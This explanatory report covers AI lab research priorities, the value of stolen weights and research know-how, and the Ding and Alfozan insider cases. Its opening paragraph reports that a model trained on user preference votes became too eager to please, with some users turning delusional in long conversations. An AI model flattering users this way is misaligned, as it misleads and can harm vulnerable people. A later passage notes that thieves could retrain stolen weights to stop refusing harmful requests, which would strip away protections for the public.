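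It also made the model too eager to please. Some users became delusional during long conversations, and families have sued OpenAI. The company says it is not yet clear how far AI causes such illness. Users had exposed a serious weakness, but some employees had already warned that relying too heavily on these preferences could make the model unsafe. In the code red memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and made topping LM Arena a goal. A researcher working towards general AI would have reason to object, since votes for the more likeable answer had already proved a poor guide to progress in science and reasoning.

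### The mathematics results of late 2026

OpenAI's output in late 2026 suggests that product work had not starved its research. On October 6 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

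Anthropic followed in November with a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. It did this in the same month it completed its stock market listing, 凤凰网 reports. Two companies with enormous product businesses produced some of the year's most important mathematics, so the strong version of the crowding-out argument is wrong.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because research takes time to pay off. OpenAI's mathematics model presumably builds on reasoning research that Tworek and others began well before o1 appeared in September 2024. If so, the October results come from risks OpenAI took years ago, and they don't show whether a researcher with an equally odd idea could get chips for it today. If OpenAI stopped backing such ideas in 2025, the loss might not be visible until 2028 or later. The results do support Pachocki's judgement that language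 models could still improve a great deal.

Altman admitted to TIME in August 2026 that on pretraining "we fell behind where we wanted to be", as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) reports. When the gains from larger training runs seemed to be slowing, OpenAI's researchers turned to reasoning, and Pachocki pushed hard for it. Pretraining may have lost chips and attention to reasoning research rather than to products.

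### Companies that put research first

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that put research first, but ChatGPT turned it into one of the largest companies in Silicon Valley. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. It spent about two years on research before releasing Claude, then became a product company even faster than OpenAI had.

DeepMind has the best record of any company that put research first for a long time. Google bought it in 2014 and funded most of its work with advertising revenue. That gave DeepMind years to develop AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The arrangement changed after ChatGPT appeared. Google declared its own code red in 2022, and the merged laboratory later took on the Gemini app. DeepSeek has had similar support from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge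 fund that, like Google, had another source of income and could wait for results. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with a paper explaining how it trained the model.

Newer companies without such an owner have found it harder. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in early 2025, and by that October it was selling Tinker, a service for adapting language models. In January 2026, Simo announced that two of the company's co-founders, Zoph and Luke Metz, and an early researcher, Sam Schoenholz, were returning to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Zoph was to report to Simo, on the product side, so the three do not seem to have left to avoid commercial work.

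Tworek founded Core Automation after leaving OpenAI. It aims to develop learning methods that go beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, with small teams and AI agents doing work that once took entire organisations, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The company is too young to judge, but if it succeeds with a method that OpenAI refused to fund, that would be far better evidence of crowding out than any interview with a former employee.

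Safe Superintelligence has kept most strictly to research. By November 2025, 17 months after its founding, it had released neither a model nor a product, so outsiders had almost nothing to judge its work by. It had also lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta. Even Sutskever said in his interview with Patel that month that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, because progress could take longer than he hoped and he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI before the final version was ready.

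## Why is frontier know-how worth stealing?

Stolen know-how can improve every model a thief trains afterwards, if the thief has enough chips to train them, while stolen weights provide one ready-to-run model. The value of both depends on how long a rival would need to get the same thing lawfully. In 2026 the best downloadable models were usually four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so stealing a model already on sale saves only months, and an unreleased model or an unpublished method is worth more.

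### What each asset gives a thief

A thief who runs a stolen copy of a model doesn't need an account that the owner could close, and can train the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. This matters a great deal for cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers have anything as good without safeguards. A government that stole the weights of one of these closed models would have the model's hacking skills immediately, and defenders might not know they had lost their preparation time.

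The weights reveal much less about how to build a better model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. For example, they show how many layers the network has and how large those layers are. They don't show which training data the company threw away, which runs failed, or what the researchers plan to try next.

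Final training runs were a small part of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, so a thief with the experimental results could avoid much of the other spending and apply those results to later models too. Some results are also very easy to take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an insight may fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation.

A model that could do research by itself would blur the distinction between weights and know-how, because its weights would keep producing new know-how. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that companies have strong reasons to keep such a system to themselves and foreign adversaries would be tempted to steal it. Today's models do research under supervision, so a thief who took one would get a very good research assistant but would still need researchers.

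The durations in the table are rough, and only the one for a released model's weights rests on a measured lag.

| Asset | Who holds it | How long it stays valuable | What else the thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a released model | Engineers who train and run models | About four to seven months, until a free model matches it | Chips to run it |
| Weights of an unreleased model | Researchers and testers with early access | The wait before release, plus the months above | Chips to run it |
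| Research know-how | Researchers, in code, documents, messages and memory | A few months for a setting, many years for a new kind of network | Chips for training, data and skilled staff |
| Code and training data | Engineers and data teams | Code until the next rewrite; data for several models | Engineers to adapt the code to other hardware |
| Business plans | Executives and finance staff | Until the launch or deal | A product or offer that can compete |

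### How better methods substitute for chips

Researchers put methods and chips on one scale by calculating effective computing:

$$\text{effective computing} = \text{physical computing} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Physical computing is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times fewer operations a method needs than a fixed older method to reach the same performance. A new method that halves the operations needed is therefore worth as much as doubling the number of chips.

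The best-known estimate of how fast efficiency grows comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency doubled about every eight months. A rival whose methods are 12 months old would then need

$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$$

times as much physical computing to match the leader. If the leader's training run cost $1 billion, the rival's would cost $2.8 billion, and stealing the newer methods would save $1.8 billion on that run alone.

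This estimate is old and was never precise. The figure was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the rival might need from 1.8 to 6.3 times the computing. RAND still used the eight-month figure in July 2026, but Anson Ho, the study's first author, had already moved far from it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses that efficiency grows about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. On that guess, a rival 12 months behind needs about ten times the computing. Ho acknowledges that the guess is shaky, and mentions a critic's argument that one of Ho's papers may have overstated the growth rate by as much as nine times.

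Other estimates range even more widely, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* compared methods at a fixed model size and amount of data, and found a gain of about 1.6 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running open models and found about 3 times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The highest figure, 60 times, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

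The last column of the table shows how much more computing a rival would need if its methods were seven months old.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Computing needed when seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 1.9× |
| Amodei | 4× | 2.2× |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 3.8× |
| MIRI | 60× | 11× |

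MIRI looked only at the models that had reached each level of ability with the least training computing so far. This measures how quickly the computing needed for an existing ability falls for followers, who know it is possible and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. When the rate is high, old methods need far more computing than new ones, but a stolen model also loses its value quickly. If the computing needed falls 60-fold a year, a rival who waits four months can reach the same ability with about a quarter of the computing.

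### The same secret is worth more to a bigger company

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computing in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this is wrong for the most important methods.

Researchers trained small language models and swapped modern components for older ones to see how much computing each improvement had saved. Most saved less than half the computing. The combined gain over the LSTM, an older type of network, was 7.9 times, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Someone who steals several improvements therefore can't expect the full benefit of each.

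The researchers then compared LSTMs with the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, at several scales. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, from about 6 times at the low end to 26 times in runs 30 times as large. When the results were extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the total gain from all the methods was about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing computing between a bigger model and more data.

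A company with large training runs would therefore gain more from a stolen method than a company with small ones. Such a method may also look unremarkable in a small test, so finding out that it works could take a very expensive experiment, which a thief who learns the result would not have to pay for.

The evidence for the largest gains is thin, though. The biggest models in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Google's researchers published both of the big changes, so no one had to steal them. Epoch AI suspects that much of the recent progress comes from better training data instead. If so, a company's methods for selecting and generating data might be the most useful thing to steal.

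### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding research secrets

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that protecting research secrets was "arguably even more important right now" than protecting weights. He made the argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, his essay series on the race to general AI. He thought China would gain little from stealing GPT-4 without knowing how it was made. But he believed companies were already developing the methods for much stronger models, so those methods needed protection years before the models existed.

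He expected efficiency to grow about threefold a year, so that by the time of general AI the accumulated secrets could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised China's computing costs perhaps threefold. He also expected companies to run short of training text, which would make progress depend on new ideas such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. If companies protected their secrets, a few American ones would pull far ahead. Otherwise, he predicted, they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

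That period ended in mid-2026. Aschenbrenner was right about where the next advance would come from, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning to build o1, its first reasoning model. The timing of o1 gives a rough idea of what one secret can be worth. OpenAI kept the work quiet for about ten months before releasing o1 in September 2024, according to Buck Shlegeris in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and explained how it had trained the model. A thief who took OpenAI's method at the start would have had it about 14 months before DeepSeek's explanation. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some mathematics and science tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in computing. So the secret was worth about a tenfold increase in computing on those tests, the low end of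 Aschenbrenner's range, for a little over a year.

His prediction of a leak is harder to judge. The reasoning method did reach China, but ordinary imitation is enough to explain that, since DeepSeek could study o1 like anyone else and several other companies also produced reasoning models within months. His forecast that American companies would pull far ahead depended on their keeping their secrets, so a narrow gap could result from either successful spying or ideas that were never very hard to copy.

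### How far behind the followers are

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has come from the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap between closed and open-weight models is related, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The two gaps differ somewhat because Alibaba keeps its strongest models closed and Google releases some open ones.

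Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of that gap. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking skills.

| Comparison | Lag | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, general ability | 7 months on average | Since 2023 |
| Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months | October 2025 |
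| Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| Open and closed models, hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 | Mid-2026 |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Open and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

The shortest lags probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a four-month lag would be closer to eight months. Some of the difference may be artificial, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faults can lower the scores.

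The gap looks smaller in reports that measure it in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6% in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that the shortfall was around 3% by October, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, chip problems and a crackdown on distillation.

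These reports don't necessarily conflict. When the leading models answer most of a test correctly, a difference of 3% can represent many months of work. OpenAI and Anthropic also released stronger models in November, after China Daily's figure appeared.

The followers' models have also become commercially useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026, can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. A follower that reaches a given capability a few months earlier could now gain a lot of revenue.

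### Do rivals get the ideas anyway?

Papers, gossip and job changes spread ideas without theft. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model, within seven months while knowing only the outline of its design. Their version scored about 80 on a standard measure, compared with 90 for the original, and may have used about half the computing power. Ho, who discusses the case for Epoch AI, also repeats hearsay that Anthropic rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement.

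Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce". He guesses that working at one would help him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and says this is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked. But he was judging what helps someone make AI safer, and a competitor would care more about training details.

The four-month lag supports the objection for methods in models that have already been released. Even a company that fully understood a new model on release day would need time to train its own, perhaps three months in Ho's example, which would leave only about a month for working out how the new model was made. But the lag is measured from the release date, so it excludes the time when a company uses a method privately, which was ten months for o1. A thief can get the method during those months instead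 of waiting for the paper.

Open publication helps every company, including the leaders, who read DeepSeek's papers. Researchers also move in both directions between rich and poor companies. Epoch AI concludes that this kind of copying probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, because both sides benefit. Theft from a closed company helps only the thief, so it could narrow a gap that ordinary copying doesn't.

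### Skill that is hard to write down

Some know-how is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and can't fully explain it. An engineer may recognise a failing training run from the shape of a curve without being able to state a rule. Stolen documents wouldn't fully capture this knowledge, so they would be worth less than they seem.

The Soviet atomic bomb is the usual historical comparison. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying most likely sped up the Soviet programme, but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it. Even that modest speed-up may have mattered strategically. The essay also suggests that spies can pass on some tacit knowledge, so skills that are hard to write down are only partly protected.

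The gap between models suggests that followers lack something that published methods don't supply. R1 came only four months after o1, but on the machine-learning tasks in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models had still not caught up with o1 after 11 months. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so reading about other companies' methods hasn't freed them from running their own tests. Shlegeris adds that distillation probably hides part of followers' weakness, since a model trained on a rival's outputs can perform better than its developer's own methods would allow.

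A stolen archive of experimental results would fill some of these gaps. A researcher who had run the experiments could fill more, so both researchers and files are valuable targets.

### A thief without chips

China's shortage of chips is the strongest reason to doubt that stolen know-how would change much. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the most important methods work best at large scale, a company with small training runs would also gain less from stealing them.

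A rough calculation shows how much of the gap the shortage could explain. Suppose a rival knows everything the leaders know but has a tenth of their computing. It is then behind by the time the leaders need to increase their effective computing tenfold. If their physical computing grows 4.1 times a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, and efficiency grows $a$ times a year, then

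$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(4.1\,a)}$$

With Ho's newer guess of $a = 10$, the predicted lag is about seven months, the same as the measured average for Chinese models. The chip shortage would then explain the whole gap, and Chinese companies would already know roughly what their rivals know, however they learned it. With the older rate of 2.8, the predicted lag is about 11 months. In that case, Chinese companies would be doing better than their chip supply would predict, through better methods of their own, distillation or theft.

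The Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computing for training, although the estimate of GPT-5's training computing is speculative. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts say that copying isn't the only explanation for such results, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*.

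The chip shortage is also less of an obstacle to someone who steals weights, because running a finished model for a limited number of users takes far fewer chips than training one. It hardly applies to competition within the United States, where companies such as Meta and SpaceXAI have enough chips to use a rival's unpublished method in their next large training run.

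## What do the known insider cases show?

The fullest public evidence about insiders, meaning people who misuse authorised access, comes from two American prosecutions. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of stealing files about AI supercomputers while setting up a company in China, but the judge later threw out the finding that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, is awaiting trial over a recorder hidden in a meeting room, but prosecutors have not charged him with stealing secrets. Neither case involves model weights, and prosecutors have not shown in either case that a rival or a foreign government received secrets.

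### Linwei Ding's notes

Ding moved from China to California at 23 and worked for two chip-design companies before joining Google in 2019. He had a mid-level job on the data centres that train AI models. His work covered Nvidia's chips, Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and clustering, which means linking thousands of chips to train one model. He needed internal documents for this and could read them on Google's intranet, Moma.

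The Wire China, a news magazine that followed the trial, describes how Ding copied the documents. He kept notes on his company laptop about everything from self-help books to chip design, and pasted in text and screenshots from Moma. On May 21, 2022, he converted 129 of these notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. He did the same in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600. By the spring of 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of them, about one in 12, were trade secrets.

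Ding made the first uploads in the same month as a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. He had been in touch with a recruiter in China since 2020, and the recruiter had introduced him to six companies without much success. One turned him down because he lacked experience in developing GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes. Another worried that Google's systems were so specific to the company that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. In June 2022 Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and he accepted without leaving Google.

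That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Moma. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. The law can protect even memorised facts after someone leaves, and Ding's distinction didn't help him anyway because he still worked at Google and had copied the documents.

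In early 2023 the two men tried to raise $5 million to $8 million for a system to manage large clusters of chips. Several big Chinese investors declined. One wanted a more detailed technical explanation before judging whether the plan was feasible, although Ding had already copied hundreds of documents.

Ding left Rongshu in April and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that invests in start-ups. Prosecutors said that he sent it a video explaining technology that Google had built. They also said he named a Google vice president as a reference, gave an email address that he had created himself, and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before the reference call. It is unclear whether the call took place. MiraclePlus accepted him, and in November 2023, while Google was still paying him, he presented his company on stage in Beijing. One slide described him as one of fewer than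 ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips.

### How Google missed the copying

Google came close to catching Ding in early December. Its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to his personal account, and because some contained information about employees, they suspected he might be planning to change jobs and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential Google documents from his own devices, and Fuller closed the case.

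During the call, Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m. He had left his employee badge with an intern, who swiped it occasionally so that he appeared to be at the office. She testified that he had not told her he was raising money in China, and that colleagues often swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring people to come in. Google had records of his laptop's internet address in China and his badge swipes in California, but didn't compare them.

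The volume of data partly explains why Google missed the earlier uploads. According to trial testimony, software that tracks uploads and downloads from company devices records about six million events a day. At that rate, it would have recorded roughly two billion over the 11 months Ding was copying files, so his 1,255 documents amounted to about one event in 1.6 million. A filter that wrongly flagged one event in 100,000 would still have produced 60 false alarms a day.

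Ding's method also made the files much harder to recognise. Google's software identified documents by details such as their author or internal folder, and pasting the text into his notes removed those details. He had kept notes this way since he joined the company, so the habit may have begun innocently.

In late December 2023, two days after Ding resigned, an unidentified outsider told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access within about an hour. The next morning he came to the campus with a guest badge, tried repeatedly to log in, and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop, all of which the company's logs recorded. Google went to the FBI on January 5, 2024, and agents searched his house the following day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7.

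More than 19 months had passed since the first uploads. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work against insiders was "horrific". The logs were very useful for reconstructing what Ding had done, but no one had discovered most of it from them. If Ding had raised money quietly, he would probably have been on that plane.

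### Guilty of theft but not of espionage

On January 29, 2026, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The files described Google's chip systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a specialised network card, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. An FBI official quoted there said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

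Ding's lawyers argued that the files were personal notes, kept to remember his work, and that the information in them was less secret and less valuable than Google claimed. An expert witness for the defence, Steve Novak, found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. None of this defeated the theft charges, because a person can steal a trade secret without using it.

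The espionage charges depended on what Ding intended when he took the files. Prosecutors had evidence that he wanted to work with bodies linked to the Chinese state. In November 2023 he told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, might invest 10 million yuan. Around early December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China develop world-class computing infrastructure. But he had uploaded the trade secrets earlier, between May 2022 and April 2023.

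Judge Vince Chhabria repeatedly raised this gap. At a hearing in June 2026, he said it was "very hard" to conclude what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that a jury could find he had planned to work with the Chinese state since May 2022. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when his links to the state were well established, and argued that this was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was itself a theft.

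On August 20 Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

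The acquittal means that prosecutors failed to prove Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese state. They didn't need to prove that a Chinese official gave him orders, because Chhabria had ruled before the trial that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) observes that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of knowledge or intent. A disorganised thief leaves plenty of evidence of the copying but may have had no clear plan for prosecutors to prove.

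On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

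In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities connected to MiraclePlus, accusing them of taking part in or supporting the theft, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The accusation does not fit well with the prosecutors' portrayal of MiraclePlus at trial as another organisation that Ding had deceived. But the sanctions law also covers foreigners who benefit from a significant theft, and MiraclePlus could have benefited without knowing about the theft because it owned 7% of Ding's company.

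### The recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) cites his LinkedIn profile, which lists earlier work at Meta. Prosecutors say he had no permission to enter the executive meeting room where he allegedly hid the recorder behind a television. Company leaders used the room to meet government officials and other executives, and prosecutors say the discussions covered unpublished research and business strategy. These details come from an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026).

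A recorder leaves no trace in logs like those Google used to reconstruct Ding's copying. But someone has to enter the room to install it and probably again to collect it, and anyone who looks behind the television may find it.

The device was discovered on September 30, 2026, after several days in the room. Prosecutors say security cameras recorded Alfozan entering the room and checking behind the television after he had installed the device. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes footage of him planting it on October 5, five days after its discovery. Either the date is wrong or the footage shows something else.

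OpenAI says the recorder was sophisticated, with advanced encryption and a design meant to evade detection. It also says it has evidence that Alfozan planned to place more devices elsewhere in the office. If that is right, it would be hard to explain the recorder as idle curiosity. But these claims come from OpenAI, which considers itself the victim, and no jury has heard the evidence.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him. The eavesdropping charge carries a maximum sentence of five years. It is much simpler than the charges Ding faced because prosecutors don't have to show that anyone in the room discussed a trade secret, or that Alfozan meant to help a foreign government. The charge also covers attempts, so they may not need a usable recording.

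### The alleged Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who was allegedly recruiting him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026, a blog post relaying WIRED's reporting). He also allegedly told the royal that he would stay at OpenAI until he fully owned his shares.

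An engineer with an attractive job offer might easily write the same messages. Waiting for shares to vest is common in Silicon Valley, and the parts of the messages that prosecutors have disclosed don't mention a recorder. Prosecutors have not said what they think Alfozan wanted to do with the recordings.

Prosecutors and Alfozan's lawyers also disagree about why his family was traveling to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say his wife and infant son left the day after his arrest, on one-way tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, and that Alfozan himself was "mere days" from fleeing. His lawyers say he had booked the family's flights for October 12 more than two weeks before the alleged installation, so that they could spend about two months of paternity leave there. They add that he has lived in the United States for 15 years and was due for a citizenship interview in November. Airline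 records should show when he bought the original tickets, but not why a military official would have paid for the replacements.

Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held on October 19, largely because the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his entire bail. Tse asked whether the offer would still stand at $10 million and compared it to a blank cheque, according to 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Bail gives a defendant a financial reason to return to court, but that reason mostly disappears if a government will cover any loss. Saudi Arabia also has no extradition treaty with the United States.

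On November 24 Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. This time he was to pay $500,000 himself, and three long-standing friends would guarantee the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). If he fled, both he and his friends would lose money. He also had to wear an ankle monitor.

Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, wrote in the request for release that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk wrongly assumed the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Tse cited insufficient evidence of spying for the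 Saudi government. That finding helps the defence, but a bail hearing concerns whether a defendant will return for trial, and Tse did not decide whether Alfozan planted the recorder.

The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke Alfozan's release, arguing that he had as little reason to stay as when Tse first detained him. KQED reported that a federal judge would hear the request on December 3. Alfozan had left jail by then.

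### Job offers from abroad and fake applicants

Both men considered working abroad, but the alleged role of a foreign state differs. A private recruiter introduced Ding to private companies, and Ding later looked for state partners himself. Prosecutors say a member of a ruling family repeatedly approached Alfozan. Governments that want an AI industry have good reason to recruit experienced engineers, and most people who accept such offers presumably bring only their skills.

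The FBI has warned that Chinese talent programmes encourage people to steal technology. Ding's case is weak evidence for this, because he applied to the Shanghai programme more than seven months after he finished uploading the trade secrets. He may have hoped for government support before then, but the application can't have prompted the copying.

Anthropic's filing for its share offering describes fake job applicants. A check of identity and work history before hiring could expose someone using a false identity, but it would probably have found nothing wrong with Ding or Alfozan, who had worked in the American technology industry for years under their own names. The motives of fake applicants are also harder to establish, because a company that rejects one may never learn whether the person wanted its secrets or just a salary.

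### Why known cases are a poor sample

| | Ding | Alfozan |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal documents that he could read for his job | The office; prosecutors say he had no permission to enter the room |
| Method | Pasted documents into notes and uploaded them | Allegedly hid a recorder behind a television |
| Detection | Outside tip, 19 months after the first uploads | Discovery of the device after several days |
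| Charge | Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage | Intercepting, or trying to intercept, conversations |
| Position in early December 2026 | Theft convictions under appeal; acquitted of espionage | Awaiting trial |

Both cases became public because there was something conspicuous to find. Ding advertised Google's technology to an audience, and whoever installed the recorder left it where others could find it. Eftimiades said Ding behaved as other defendants do, but more blatantly. An engineer who memorises a few experimental settings and mentions them over dinner leaves no file or device to find. Known cases therefore overrepresent clumsy thieves and people who take many documents.

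The known cases may also overrepresent thefts that failed. Ding had built very little with the files, which made it easier for his defence to argue that they were useless. If a rival had used them successfully, the result might have looked like good engineering, and Google would have had no obvious reason to suspect theft.

Companies also decide which incidents to report. When Fuller closed his inquiry on December 8, Google had a signed statement and, as far as the evidence shows, did not intend to call the FBI. Without the tip three weeks later, the case would have remained a private personnel matter involving 66 files. Other companies may have similar undisclosed inquiries in their records.

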